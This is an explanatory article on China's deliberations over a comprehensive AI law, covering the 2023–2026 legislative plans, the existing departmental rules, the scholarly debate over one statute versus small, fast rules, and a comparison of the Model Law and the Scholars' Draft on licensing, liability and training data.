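# Xin Yongfei on a comprehensive artificial intelligence law for China

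## Xin Yongfei, CAICT and China's planned AI law

Xin Yongfei is a policy researcher at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. CAICT researchers, ministries, legislators and law professors have considered whether China should pass a comprehensive AI law. This would be a single national statute covering AI as a whole, whereas China now has separate rules for particular technologies and uses. The European Union adopted such a law, the AI Act, in 2024. China's cabinet, the State Council, included an AI law in its annual legislative plan in 2023, and several government bodies promised in 2026 to speed up the work. As of November 2026, China still had no national law on AI.

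### Xin's career and CAICT's role

Xin has served as vice director of CAICT's policy and economy research department, with the rank of senior engineer, according to *Xin Yongfei*, an undated biography on the website of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications. Xin also sat on two expert groups, one advising the industry ministry's Communications Science and Technology Committee on the business side of telecoms and the other covering internet applications, and on an equipment manufacturing committee at the China Institute of Communications. Xin completed research projects for the ministry and for the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, and took part in policy work on Made in China 2025, the programme to upgrade Chinese manufacturing, and on Internet Plus, which was meant to bring the internet into older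 industries.

The biography lists Xin's main fields as the growth of the information and communications industry, high-tech industrial policy, and the merging of information technology with manufacturing, but not AI or law. Someone with that background might well judge an AI law first by its effect on the industry, but this is a guess based on the biography. The biography is also undated, so it is not evidence of the post Xin holds in 2026.

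CAICT is a research body, not a regulator. Its *新基建产品手册* (2020), a catalogue of its work on new infrastructure, describes the institute as directly subordinate to the industry ministry and as supporting the ministry on major strategies, plans, policies, technical standards, testing and certification. CAICT employs both policy advisers and product testers, which is unusual for a think tank.

CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (January 2026), a report on AI safety governance, builds on the institute's 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI, its 2022 safety framework and its two 2024 reports on governance and risk. It argues that older management mechanisms fit AI badly, that methods for testing and defence are still immature, and that companies urgently need an overall framework for action. The framework it offers is for industrial practice, and someone could want such a framework without wanting a statute,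 or the reverse.

CAICT staff have also joined the legal debate. Cheng Ying, a researcher at the institute, was one of eight contributors to a journal forum on whether an AI law is necessary and feasible (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *人工智能法*). The editors convened it after groups of scholars had circulated unofficial model drafts. They noted that most academics writing on the subject by then wanted faster legislation, while the law's aims, structure and detailed rules remained in dispute. Nothing in the forum indicates that Xin or the institute shares Cheng's position.

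The institute is linked to the ministry by people as well as projects. On 20 September 2026 the State Council appointed Yu Xiaohui, a former president of CAICT, as vice minister of industry and information technology, according to C114's *余晓晖任工业和信息化部副部长* (2026).

### From a State Council plan to the legislature

A law that the Chinese government proposes usually appears first in the State Council's legislative work plan, a yearly list of the bills it means to send to the legislature and the regulations it means to issue itself. The State Council's General Office (2025) issued the 2025 plan on 4 May 2025. Under the plan's instructions, a ministry or agency drafts the bill and must consult every other department whose duties the bill touches. If the bill would create licences, cost public money, change tax breaks or reassign responsibilities, the drafter also needs the consent of the authorities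 in charge of those matters. The Ministry of Justice then examines the draft. It can send back a poor draft, mediate between departments that disagree, and organise the drafting itself for a major bill that the party leadership wants quickly.

The State Council then submits the bill to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature. The Standing Committee reviews and passes most national laws between the NPC's yearly full sessions.

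The State Council lists bills it will "submit" (*tiqing*) to the Standing Committee in the coming year separately from those it is "preparing to submit" (*yubei tiqing*), a distinction that matters a great deal for the AI law. In 2025 there were 16 bills to submit, each listed with the department responsible for drafting it. There were 25 in preparation, and the General Office named no department for any of them.

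In its own plan for 2026, the NPC Standing Committee (2026) listed 15 bills for continued review and 19 for a first review. Below these, it listed preparatory projects, which "the parties concerned" are to continue researching and drafting while the Standing Committee decides, as circumstances allow, whether to take them up.

These lists are only a rough guide to whether and when legislators will review a bill. Of the 16 bills that the State Council planned to submit in 2025, seven were still awaiting a first review in the Standing Committee's 2026 plan, including the finance law and the revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. Revisions of the Teachers Law and the law on tax collection moved up from "preparing to submit" in 2025 to first review in 2026, while the telecommunications law stayed in the preparatory group.

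### The AI law in the plans, 2023 to 2026

The State Council released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June, some months after ChatGPT had made generative AI a public concern. According to Caixin's *China Puts Drafting AI Law on National Legislative Agenda* (2023), the plan included "preparing an AI draft law for review" by the Standing Committee. The timeline was unclear.

People often say that a draft was due before the legislature in 2024. The American law firm Akin wrote in *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) that, under the State Council's 2024 plan, the cabinet "will submit the draft AI Law" to the Standing Committee for review that year. Taken literally, Akin's wording would move the bill up to the list for submission.

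There are good reasons to doubt it. When the next plan came out, the consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025) that the AI law "did not advance on the priority ladder". That would be an odd way to describe a bill that had been at the top of the ladder a year earlier and had now dropped off it. Most likely, Akin's short summary left out the word "preparing". In any case, no review followed. If the Standing Committee had begun reviewing an AI bill in 2024 or 2025 without passing it, the bill should be among the 15 it listed for continued review in 2026, and it is not.

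For 2025 the wording changed. The plan from the General Office has one short sentence on the subject, at the end of a paragraph about science, education and culture: "advance legislative work on the healthy development of artificial intelligence." The State Council no longer referred to an AI law, and it put the item neither among the bills to submit nor among those in preparation. The annex of bills and drafting departments has no entry for AI. (The General Office published the plan with cuts, so the full version may contain more.)

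This may have been a demotion, but "legislative work" is also a broader phrase than "a draft AI law" and can include amendments to existing statutes. In October 2025 the Standing Committee took up such an amendment, to the Cybersecurity Law.

On 9 March 2026 the Standing Committee's annual work report promised more research on legislation for AI and other fields. Xu Anbiao, a member of the committee, told the Global Times (2026) that AI legislation was a challenge for the whole world and that China had to balance regulating with safeguarding. On 12 March the justice minister, He Rong, said that China would accelerate research on AI legislation to foster innovation. Xinhua's *China to accelerate legislative research on AI, low-altitude economy* (2026) reported that He Rong also said the country had to guard against risks and ensure both development and security, the paired aims of Chinese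 AI policy.

The two plans for 2026 both came out on 11 May. Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*, an interview with two legal scholars, quotes the AI passages from both. The State Council's plan calls for better AI governance and faster progress on "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. The corresponding sentence in 2025 did not include the word "comprehensive" (*zonghexing*). The State Council also wants faster legislation on what all AI depends on, such as data, computing power, algorithms, property rights, cybersecurity and supply-chain security, and on important areas of application. It evidently expects a comprehensive law and narrower rules to coexist.

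The Standing Committee was more cautious. Its leadership had approved its plan in principle on 24 December 2025 and revised it on 20 April 2026, and the plan includes AI only among the preparatory projects. In that category, the Standing Committee first lists 22 laws to enact or amend, then mentions four fields in which projects are under way: the fiscal and tax system, support for agriculture, online violence, and the healthy development of AI. The two documents are compatible, because a government can hurry its drafting while the legislature leaves the date open. But the Standing Committee would have to review the bill, and it set aside no slot for one in 2026.

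The Ministry of Justice repeated the State Council's wording later that month. Vice minister Wu Zeng said at a press conference, which GMT8 Press' *The 2026 legislative work plan, including the drafting of financial laws* (2026) dates to 27 May, that the government would speed up its research on comprehensive AI legislation and move it forward. Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等* (2026) reports that Wu listed the item under the promotion of technological innovation, next to a law on the low-altitude economy of drones and small aircraft. In the same speech, Wu praised "small, fast and flexible" legislation (*xiao kuai ling*), which means passing short rules for one problem at a time, as a way to respond quickly.

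The NDRC spoke next, on 31 July. In its headline, IT Home's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reports that the commission will speed up the "AI Law", written as the title of a statute. The article quotes the spokesman, Jiang Yi, on trillion-parameter Chinese models, on monitoring and early warning of AI risks, and on the effects of AI on jobs, but does not mention a law. The business newspaper 21st Century Business Herald ran nearly the same headline over a video, as Sina Finance's *让AI跑得既快又稳！国家发展改革委：加快人工智能法立法进程* (2026) shows. Two newsrooms probably did not invent the same phrase, but a headline is weak evidence that the government has settled on one statute with that name.

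Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, made a firmer statement at a press conference on 3 November, saying that China would draw systematically on its experience of governing AI and accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" legislation. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) describes the purpose of that legislation as putting up the "four beams and eight pillars" of a legal system for AI, a Chinese idiom for the main frame of a building. Wang also promised further rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, as well as safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

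This goes beyond the May plan in that "foundational" implies a law that would guide other rules. Such a law would be closer to a single framework statute than "comprehensive legislation" has to be. Caixin's report does not give a date for a draft or name a drafting department.

### The rules already in force

While the comprehensive law is in preparation, Chinese agencies regulate AI mainly through departmental rules, which ministries issue and which rank below laws passed by the legislature. Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) describe the main ones in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide for companies from the law firm Han Kun. The rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require providers to let users switch off personalised recommendations and forbid them to use people's habits to charge unreasonably different prices. Providers whose algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people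 must also file them with the authorities and assess their security. The rules on deep synthesis, in force since January 2023, cover artificial text, voices, images and virtual people, and require clear labels on services that could mislead, such as face-swapping. The interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They apply to services for the public in China, exempt pure research and internal use, and make providers responsible for the lawfulness of their training data. Agencies have since added rules on labelling AI-generated content (September 2025), on ethics review (March 2026) and on chatbots that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction (July 2026). A recent amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, a statute, also contains provisions on AI. According to Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025), the draft article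 called for support for basic research and key algorithms, better AI infrastructure and ethical norms.

The low rank of most of these rules limits how courts can use them. The generative AI measures, which seven departments issued together, forbid providers to infringe intellectual property when they train a model. In *破解AI治理难题，立法该如何发力？* (Zhong 2026), the lawyer Zeng Lin explains that courts may cite the measures when they reason about a provider's duty of care or industry standards, but not as the direct legal basis for ruling on who owns a work or whether someone has infringed its copyright. For that, Zeng says, China will need to revise its Copyright Law and issue judicial interpretations and guiding cases.

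## Whether and how China should legislate: Xin's view and the debate

Xin does not discuss an AI law in any known article, interview or talk. Xin's views on whether China needs one, when it should pass one and what it might learn from the EU are therefore unknown.

The closest source from CAICT is an essay by Xin's colleague Cheng Ying, published in a May 2024 forum in Beihang University's social science journal. Yang, Zhang and colleagues list Cheng as a senior engineer at CAICT's institute of policy and economics. That appears to be Xin's unit in the ITU biography, but the essay gives only Cheng's views. Cheng also had a stake in the outcome. Zhang and Yang's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, an unofficial bill known as the Scholars' Draft, lists Cheng among its drafters.

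### Cheng Ying's case for a light, general law

In the Beihang forum essay, Cheng starts from the premise that the party leadership has already decided to legislate on AI, and asks what kind of law it should be. Cheng therefore never argues directly that one statute would work better than improved separate rules, but does report that companies complain they find it hard to tell where legal duties end and ethical ones begin, or how the official assessment of large models relates to the ethics review of scientific work, which it partly duplicates. Cheng wants the law to set up one system of assessment and review and to make clear which regulators are in charge. Presumably only a law that ranks above the existing rules could do that, though Cheng does not say so.

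The law should be "coarse rather than fine" (*yi cu bu yi xi*), a common Chinese drafting maxim. It would set out principles and provide for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Laws for particular industries would settle questions such as when a self-driving car may be tested on the road or who is responsible when medical AI makes a mistake. Cheng adds that the Civil Code, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law already have preliminary rules on deepfakes and face recognition, so the new law has to fit with them.

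Cheng wants both development and security but says much more about development. China is near the front in AI but still catching up, and Cheng fears that treating all AI alike would slow it further. Cheng argues that regulators should focus on a defined set of systems, chosen by use, capability and number of users, and regulate the rest more lightly. As support, Cheng cites the EU AI Act, most of whose duties apply only to high-risk systems, and President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Cheng reads as requiring disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4.

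Cheng's most specific proposal is about training data. Chinese developers train their large models mostly on foreign open-source datasets, according to research Cheng cites. Domestic datasets draw mainly on local government portals and the main news sites, because copyright makes it hard to include commercial data or the journal articles in CNKI, China's largest academic database. Cheng would let developers train on a copyrighted work without permission or payment if the use transforms the work, does not interfere with its normal use, and does not unreasonably harm the owner's interests. Developers would still have to respect authors' right to be credited, but Cheng does not explain how they could do so for the millions of authors in a training set.

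Cheng also objects that Chinese rules tend to place liability on the company that offers an AI service, which often has little control over the underlying model. Cheng argues that the law should divide responsibility between those who make foundation models (large general-purpose models) and those who build on them, exempt open-source models, and give providers a safe harbour if they remove unlawful material once notified. Small companies would get simpler filing and help with the cost of testing, since identical duties favour large firms. Cheng also proposes public research money, tax relief for research spending and venture investment, and favourable procurement policies.

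With these measures, the law is no longer very coarse. Most of them could also go into other statutes. Legislators could put a training exception into the Copyright Law, which the lawyer Zeng Lin wants revised anyway, and tax relief into tax law. Cheng's better argument for a single AI law is that reviews are duplicated and regulators' responsibilities are unclear, but the essay is cautious on this point. Cheng asks for clarity about which regulators are responsible, then ends by advising legislators to leave room for later reforms of how agencies coordinate.

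### Overlap, gaps and low rank

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), is more definite in the same forum. Zhou wants the law to name one competent authority for AI and spell out its duties, so that companies do not face "nine dragons controlling the water", a Chinese phrase for too many bodies managing the same thing. Zhou also argues that existing AI rules are inadequate because their low legal rank limits what they can cover and what means of control they can use.

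Han Xuzhi of East China University of Political Science and Law points to a gap in China's rules on recommendation algorithms and generative AI, which cover services but not products such as self-driving cars and surgical robots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, led the drafting of those rules, and its remit limited them to services. Han wants a law that covers both, from development through supply to use, with exceptions for pure research, free open-source releases, personal or household use, and the military.

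Xu Wei and Zhang Limei (2024), in *人工智能立法*, find five faults in China's AI lawmaking: unclear aims, an incomplete system of laws, uncertainty over who regulates, rigid methods and poorly drawn jurisdiction. They propose a general law with specific laws beneath it.

Someone who accepts all these complaints could still oppose a single statute, because China could fix many of the faults separately. Legislators could raise the rank of the most important rules, and they could pass a law on self-driving cars without passing one on AI. Zhi Zhenfeng, a researcher at the CASS Institute of Law who favours waiting, makes much the same point in Legal Daily's interview. He proposes moving the rules on algorithm filing, transparency and security assessment to a higher legal level in due course, to give them more authority and make them easier to enforce. (The English excerpts in China Daily's *AI governance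 calls for effective legislation* (2026) describe the current rules as "administrative regulations", but Zhi's word is *guizhang*, which means departmental rules.) The two sides therefore largely agree that the rules' low rank is a problem.

Han objects to this kind of fix, arguing that if legislators split the AI law into separate laws for components such as data and computing power, they would lose sight of the law's purpose and blur the line between AI law and internet law. This is a fair warning about laws on components, but it is weaker against laws on uses, which deal with people and products directly.

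Overlap between regulators is harder to fix piece by piece, because one ministry cannot take powers from another by issuing a rule. Several ministries can issue a rule jointly, as seven departments did for generative AI, but each keeps its own powers. A statute could decide which agency leads. However, the overlapping agencies must consent to any bill that reassigns their responsibilities, so they have a say in whether it ends the overlap.

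### Small, fast and flexible legislation

China already uses the main alternative, *xiao kuai ling* legislation. The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*, a guide for lawyers, calls this a "small-incision" approach, in which the framework develops along with the technology.

There is some evidence that adaptive regulation works. In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) examine self-driving vehicles and AI in finance, where regulators began with pilot projects and local experiments and then moved on to national standards. They conclude that this approach balances innovation with the control of risk. But transport and finance had their own regulators long before AI arrived, so these cases offer little evidence about uses of AI that no single ministry clearly oversees.

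Yao Xu, secretary-general of the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance and a researcher at Fudan University, makes the fullest case for small steps in *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (Fudan University, 2026). Yao says that the wider effects of a new technology may take ten years to show, and that a law usually meets little resistance once people understand them. But Yao argues that AI changes too quickly for this pattern to hold, and that a rushed law would fall behind and might achieve little. China also has a "toolbox" of rules, such as the filing requirement for generative AI, that work fairly well and that regulators can keep improving. Yao concludes that an all-encompassing law is "by no means the best path" and that China should adjust the rules it has.

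Yao cites the EU as a warning. It legislated early and is still arguing over how to apply its rules for high-risk uses, and Yao expects later changes to be extremely difficult. Yao sees a similar problem with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. Other countries began to borrow from it in 2016 and often took three or four years to pass their own versions, by which time Europe was having doubts about the original. Yet Yao thinks the sorting of systems by risk in the EU's AI Act is worth trying in China. Two years earlier, Cheng had cited the same Act as a model of restraint because so much of AI falls outside its main duties. Both could be right, since Cheng was looking at the Act's scope and Yao at the difficulty of applying it.

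Some of these points are weaker arguments against a Chinese statute than Yao suggests. The GDPR example is a good reason not to copy a foreign law, but it doesn't count against China writing its own. The interview's introduction also reports that the EU proposed in 2025 to relax its limits on using data to train models, so statutes can evidently be reopened, though slowly.

Small rules also need revision. Yao notes that the interim measures on generative AI are nearly three years old and that nearly 800 models have completed the filing procedure, and says it is "worth discussing" whether the procedure needs reform. The rules on sending data abroad date from 2024, and Yao already wants them adapted to companies that use computing power in several countries. Both cases support Yao's call for faster revision, and they also show that small rules are not always very fast or flexible.

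### Zhi Zhenfeng's conditions for a unified law

Zhi does not reject a comprehensive law. The approach Zhi described to Legal Daily is to explore separate fields first, deal with concrete problems quickly, and pass a unified AI law when the time is ripe. Zhi gives three reasons for this order. First, China has experience with small, fast rules, and they have worked. Second, because AI is so varied, rules for particular fields can be more precise, while a law that tries to cover everything may end up as empty principles. Third, court cases, local legislation and experimental rules will provide material for the later national law.

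The time will be ripe, Zhi says, when three conditions hold:

- legislators understand the inner regularities of AI and how it develops;
- they know enough about its uses and about the industry to decide what to regulate and how firmly;
- they have a grasp of how existing AI rules and their enforcement work.

The third condition seems nearly met, since Zhi praises the experience China has already gained from its rules. The second will be met at different times in different industries, which supports separate laws but also a general law that leaves industries to their own rules. The first is the most troublesome because Zhi gives no test for it, and a technology that keeps changing may never be understood in that sense. Anyone who wanted to delay the law could therefore cite this condition indefinitely.

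In 2024, several participants in the Beihang forum had already responded to the worry about speed. Zhao Jingwu, a law professor at Beihang, and Zhou Ruijue, a postdoctoral researcher in computer science there, argued that even after newer systems such as Sora and Claude appeared, the risks of generative AI were settling into known types and had not gone far beyond what legislators could imagine. By 2026, however, Chinese agencies were making rules for companion chatbots, so the list of types was not yet complete.

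Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law had a better answer, which was to build revision into the law. The statute would require the competent authority to grade AI systems by their importance and the harm they could do, and to update the grades as technology and uses change. Changes in the field would then require new guidance more often than new legislation. The drawback is that many of the rules companies must follow would again be in low-ranking documents, one of the problems the statute was supposed to fix.

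### What one law could settle

The debate is partly about how much the law should cover. Few supporters of an AI law are asking for the "super-law" that Yao objects to. In the forum, Zheng Zhifeng of Southwest University of Political Science and Law distinguishes an AI law from AI legislation as a whole, and warns against expecting one law to do everything the wider legislation should. Zheng argues that no code has ever covered everything its society needed, and that even China's Civil Code leaves a great deal out. An AI law would also span public and private law, where scholars have yet to agree on basic categories.

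Zheng would therefore have the law set out what China has already learned, including the shared ground in AI ethics, the useful parts of local legislation, and answers to the industry's main difficulties, such as liability. It would leave out matters on which there is no consensus, such as property rights in data. It could cover typical uses in general terms, but their problems differ too much for one set of answers. The main worry is accidents with self-driving cars, data handling with face recognition, and copyright with generative AI. Clauses deferring to other laws would leave room to handle these problems separately.

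If the law leaves out whatever is disputed or technical, it may end up as the collection of empty principles that Zhi fears. Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, suggested a way around this in the Legal Daily interview, though not in direct reply to Zhi. Dai thinks the law should concentrate on two frameworks. The first would guide or oblige everyone in the AI industry to attend to certain social values and rights, and the second would set out who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. The first could easily become vague, but the second is specific without depending on any particular technology. It also deals with the overlap between regulators, the problem that separate rules handle worst.

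Dai's second framework would leave open how far the law should favour development over caution. Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, writing in the forum, would make security a basic aim of the law and carry it through every chapter. Yang asks for limits on systems that rate people socially, judge them from biometric data, or read their emotions at work and in school, but warns that overly harsh control could stifle the technology. Zhang Linghan quotes the line "not developing is the greatest insecurity", from a report of Premier Li Qiang's meeting with German business leaders in 2023. Zhao and Zhou go further, calling innovation the law's first aim and saying that legal scholars preoccupied with risk have often neglected it. They would leave innovation mainly to the market, with the state supplying algorithms, computing power and data where the market fails.

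*中國人工智能立法* (2026), an essay in the Hong Kong journal *Twenty-First Century*, attributes the demand for early, strict and comprehensive regulation to "risk anxiety". According to the essay, people who reason this way treat discrimination, job losses and a distant loss of human control as if they were all arriving together, and AI as if it were one thing. The essay instead sees the problem as a mismatch between what AI can do (*neng*) and the intelligence that should go with that ability (*zhi*), and argues that the law should fit both to the task. This is a useful warning against legislating from a list of fears, but it is not an argument against a general law, which can treat different systems differently.

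People close to the government have continued to press for legislation. On 24 December 2025, Legal Daily published an opinion piece by Shi Jianzhong, a government adviser and vice president of China University of Political Science and Law. MLex's *Top China legal adviser calls for advancing AI lawmaking* (2025) reports that Shi called for progress on a law for the healthy development of AI, the same phrase the official plans use.

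Wang Hongyu, a division chief in the research office of the Standing Committee's Legislative Affairs Commission, wrote about AI legislation in the journal *Studies on Intelligent Society* in 2026. MLex's *China signals tailored approach to AI law as new risks mount* (2026) reports that Wang's article contains both new priorities and continuity with earlier policy. "Tailored" could describe a series of narrow rules or a general law that treats different kinds of AI differently, and a division chief does not make that choice. But Wang's office serves the body that would review the bill, so the article is a better guide to thinking inside the legislature than university scholars' writing.

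## How the scholars' drafts combine promotion and risk control

Chinese law professors have turned many of these arguments into full bills. The two main ones are the Model Law, from a project at CASS, and the Scholars' Draft, from a group led by Zhang Linghan. Zhejiang University published a third in September 2026. All three offer the AI industry public support and try to control its risks, but their drafters disagree about how much a company should have to do before it starts work.

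### Who wrote the two main drafts

The Model Law came out of a CASS research project on how China reviews the ethics of AI and regulates it. Wang and colleagues date version 1.0 to 15 August 2023, version 1.1 to 7 September 2023 and version 2.0 to 16 April 2024, and they credit version 2.0 to Zhou Hui and others. Zhou is the CASS scholar who complained in the Beihang forum about too many regulators. The article numbers below come from version 1.0, which is available in English as DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023).

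Zhang and Yang released the Scholars' Draft with five colleagues on 16 March 2024. Cheng Ying of CAICT was one of the five, and the other drafters were academics at six universities. Xin was not in the group. Six of the seven drafters also wrote for the Beihang forum, as did Zhou Hui, so seven of the forum's eight contributors had helped to write one of the two drafts. The forum is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese legal scholars in general think.

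Neither draft has official standing. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists one of them, the *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024), as proposed but not enacted. Unofficial drafts can still matter in China. Wang and colleagues note that experts did much to shape the Personal Information Protection Law.

### Licences and registration in the Model Law

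The Model Law would require developers and providers to get a licence for AI products and services on a "negative list" (Article 23). They would only have to register the others. A national AI authority would draw up the list and update it periodically. It would consider how important a type of AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm could follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it.

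This test concerns attack and misuse, so a hiring system that discriminates while working as its maker intended does not clearly meet it. The draft also leaves the authority to draw up the list, which it would have to publish at least six months before the law took effect (Article 73). Until the authority published it, a company could not be sure whether it needed a licence.

A company would need the licence both before it began research and development and before it offered a product (Article 24). Under Article 25, the applicant must be a legal entity established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It needs specialists in quality, safety, human oversight and compliance, internal systems for data security and ethics review, an emergency plan, and adequate premises and money. It must also submit a safety assessment (Article 26). The authority has 10 working days for a preliminary check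 and 45 days to decide, which it can extend by 10 (Article 27).

A licensed company must apply again if technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risk (Article 29). This could be the most burdensome rule in the draft, since a developer that improves its model every few months might spend much of the year waiting for approval. It must also keep technical documents, run a quality management system, and make sure people can step in or take over while the AI is running (Articles 42 and 50). The authority can revoke the licence of a company that has repeated safety incidents and does not correct the problem (Article 28).

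For a product that is not on the list, the provider registers within 10 working days of launch (Article 44). It submits basic details, the types of algorithm it uses and its own safety assessment, and the authority issues a registration number within 30 working days if the documents are complete (Article 45). The provider does not need permission before launching, but it must audit its compliance at least every two years (Article 46).

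Wang and colleagues describe registration as a minimal administrative burden, which may be true for one company. But the rule would cover nearly everyone who offers AI commercially or to the public, and Article 71 defines AI broadly enough to include systems that only predict or recommend. The existing filing rule for recommendation algorithms is much narrower, so registration, the Model Law's light option, would mean new paperwork for many companies that now file nothing.

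Developers of foundation models have extra duties whether or not their models are on the list. Article 43 requires them to publish a social responsibility report every year and to set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development.

A new National AI Office would be in charge, with other departments cooperating (Article 12). It would write detailed rules, monitor risks, handle complaints and investigate violations (Article 51). Zhou intends the office to address the overlap between regulators, but it is probably the hardest part of the draft to get past the ministries that would lose influence. For serious violations, the office could impose fines of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 4% of the previous year's revenue (Article 61). Article 63 sets a similar 4% limit for working without a licence, but version 1.0, a working draft, cites the wrong article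 for the licensing rule.

By version 2.0, according to Wang and colleagues, the drafters had added an expert committee on AI ethics, specific duties for state bodies and platform operators, and tax benefits for investment in AI safety. The drafters kept the negative list and the central authority. Wang and colleagues call the additions a turn towards "pro-innovation incentives", but only the tax benefits clearly fit that description, and they reward spending on safety.

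### Critical AI in the Scholars' Draft

In the journal article *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?*, Zhang Linghan (2024) argues for a lighter law that aims to promote development and takes the form of "general principles" (*zongze shi*), with China improving the system in steps. Zhang reasons that AI's development is uncertain, that Chinese conditions differ from those abroad, and that countries are competing over rules as well as technology. Zhang would draw on China's earlier internet laws and borrow selectively from foreign ones.

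The Scholars' Draft has no negative list. It puts special duties on "critical AI", which Article 50 defines as:

- AI in critical information infrastructure;
- AI with a significant effect on individuals' rights, such as life, freedom and dignity;
- foundation models that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and use;
- other cases that laws or administrative regulations specify.

The draft gives no figure for the "certain level", so regulators would decide which models count. They would also grade AI more generally by its importance and the harm it could do (Article 61). This grading test covers harm from a system that nobody has attacked or misused, unlike the Model Law's test for the negative list.

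Regulators would identify critical AI and notify the provider, which would have seven working days to register (Article 53). The provider would have to set up a security management unit and name a person responsible for it (Article 52), assess risks at least once a year (Article 54), tell users about the risks it finds (Article 55) and prepare an emergency plan (Article 56). If it merged or dissolved, it would have to report this and deal with the AI as the regulator required (Article 57). Regulators could also carry out random inspections and order outside audits (Article 62).

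Under the draft, companies would have special duties only after regulators had designated their AI as critical, but other obligations would apply without designation. Every developer and provider must assess safety risks before offering a product, though it may do the assessment itself (Article 42), and companies must still obtain any licence that another law requires (Article 49). Wang and colleagues write that companies would have compliance obligations only after designation, which is true only of the special duties.

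The drafters would have existing departments supervise AI in their own fields (Article 59), under a national coordination mechanism (Article 58), rather than create a single regulator. Ministries would find this easier to accept than a National AI Office, but it would do less to reduce the overlap that Cheng and Zhou both complain about.

### Liability and training data

Under Article 85, when an ordinary AI product or service causes damage, the provider is liable if it has failed to meet its duties. For critical AI, the provider is liable unless it can prove that it was not at fault, so an injured person would not have to prove fault. Read literally, Article 66 of the Model Law is more lenient, because it makes providers liable only if they have breached a duty and cannot prove that they were not at fault.

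Article 90 of the Scholars' Draft makes companies that build on someone else's foundation model liable for what they build. The foundation model's provider shares the liability if it knew or should have known about illegal use and did nothing, unless the model is open source.

Chinese courts have since moved in a similar direction without a new statute. The Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on AI disputes on 7 September 2026. Shen Weixing, who heads an institute for AI and law at Tsinghua University, explains in CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026) that the court makes liability depend on fault and favours an exemption for open-source AI, because its developers give their work away and cannot control what others do with it. When a car with driver assistance crashes, the driver, manufacturer and seller divide liability according to their responsibility, or equally if the court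 cannot separate their shares. The opinion leaves less for an AI law to settle, although legislators could still add the stricter rule for critical AI.

The drafts differ more sharply over training data. Article 24 of the Scholars' Draft is essentially the copyright exception that Cheng argued for in the forum, and it requires developers to mark the source conspicuously. The exception's scope would depend largely on how courts read the condition that training must not "unreasonably harm" the owner's interests. A publisher might argue, for example, that a model trained on its textbooks draws readers away from them.

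Zhong reports that some Chinese books now carry a printed warning against using them to train AI. The warning would not stop a developer who met the conditions of Article 24, because that developer would not need consent. The Model Law contains no comparable exception. It calls for the state to explore intellectual property rules suited to AI (Article 10) and for companies to respect existing rights (Article 14).

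### Where promotion and control conflict

Both drafts have a full chapter on promotion, and each also softens its controls elsewhere.

| Measure | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Public computing platforms; support for private ones (Art. 16) | Public computing platforms, with access for smaller firms (Art. 16) |
| Data | Shared databases and more public data (Art. 18) | Public data pools (Art. 21); training exception (Art. 24) |
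| Money | Government investment funds (Art. 21) | Funds for basic research; tax credits for firms with key projects (Art. 29) |
| Procurement | Priority for safe and reliable AI (Art. 22) | Priority for safe and reliable AI (Art. 29) |
| Supervised trials | Regulatory sandbox (Art. 56) | Pilots with easier entry or reduced liability (Art. 66) |
| Leniency | No penalty for listed minor violations (Art. 55); exemption for effective compliance (Art. 69) | Lighter or no penalty for effective compliance and cooperation (Art. 93) |
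| Exclusions | None | Personal or family use, scientific research, free and open-source AI (Art. 95) |

Most of the support for computing power, data and research is in sentences that begin "the State supports" or "the State encourages" and set no sum or deadline. A company would have little basis to sue if it didn't receive computing power, though a regulator could fine it for failing to meet a safety duty. The support companies could rely on is in the exceptions, lighter penalties and exclusions.

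The Model Law puts risk control ahead of promotion at the research stage. Article 17 provides for support for innovation in foundation models, but a developer whose model is on the negative list may not begin research without a licence. The sandbox might help, but the draft lets the authority set the sandbox's conditions and does not clearly waive the licence.

The Model Law is lenient towards companies that have broken the rules. Under Article 69, if a violator's compliance programme passes an evaluation, its case must be treated as minor and exempted from administrative punishment. The article has no exception for serious violations. The equivalent provision in the Scholars' Draft is stricter, because the company must also cooperate, correct the problem and accept punishment, and the regulator may still refuse to reduce the penalty. The Scholars' Draft also sets a higher maximum fine, 5%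 of turnover, and lets regulators bar managers from senior posts (Article 82).

The Scholars' Draft most clearly puts promotion ahead of risk control in its treatment of powerful models released free and open source. Article 95 exempts these models from the law altogether, even if they are large enough to count as critical AI. If large foundation models are dangerous enough to need special duties, there is little reason to drop those duties when anyone can download the model, so the drafters evidently put the growth of open-source AI first.

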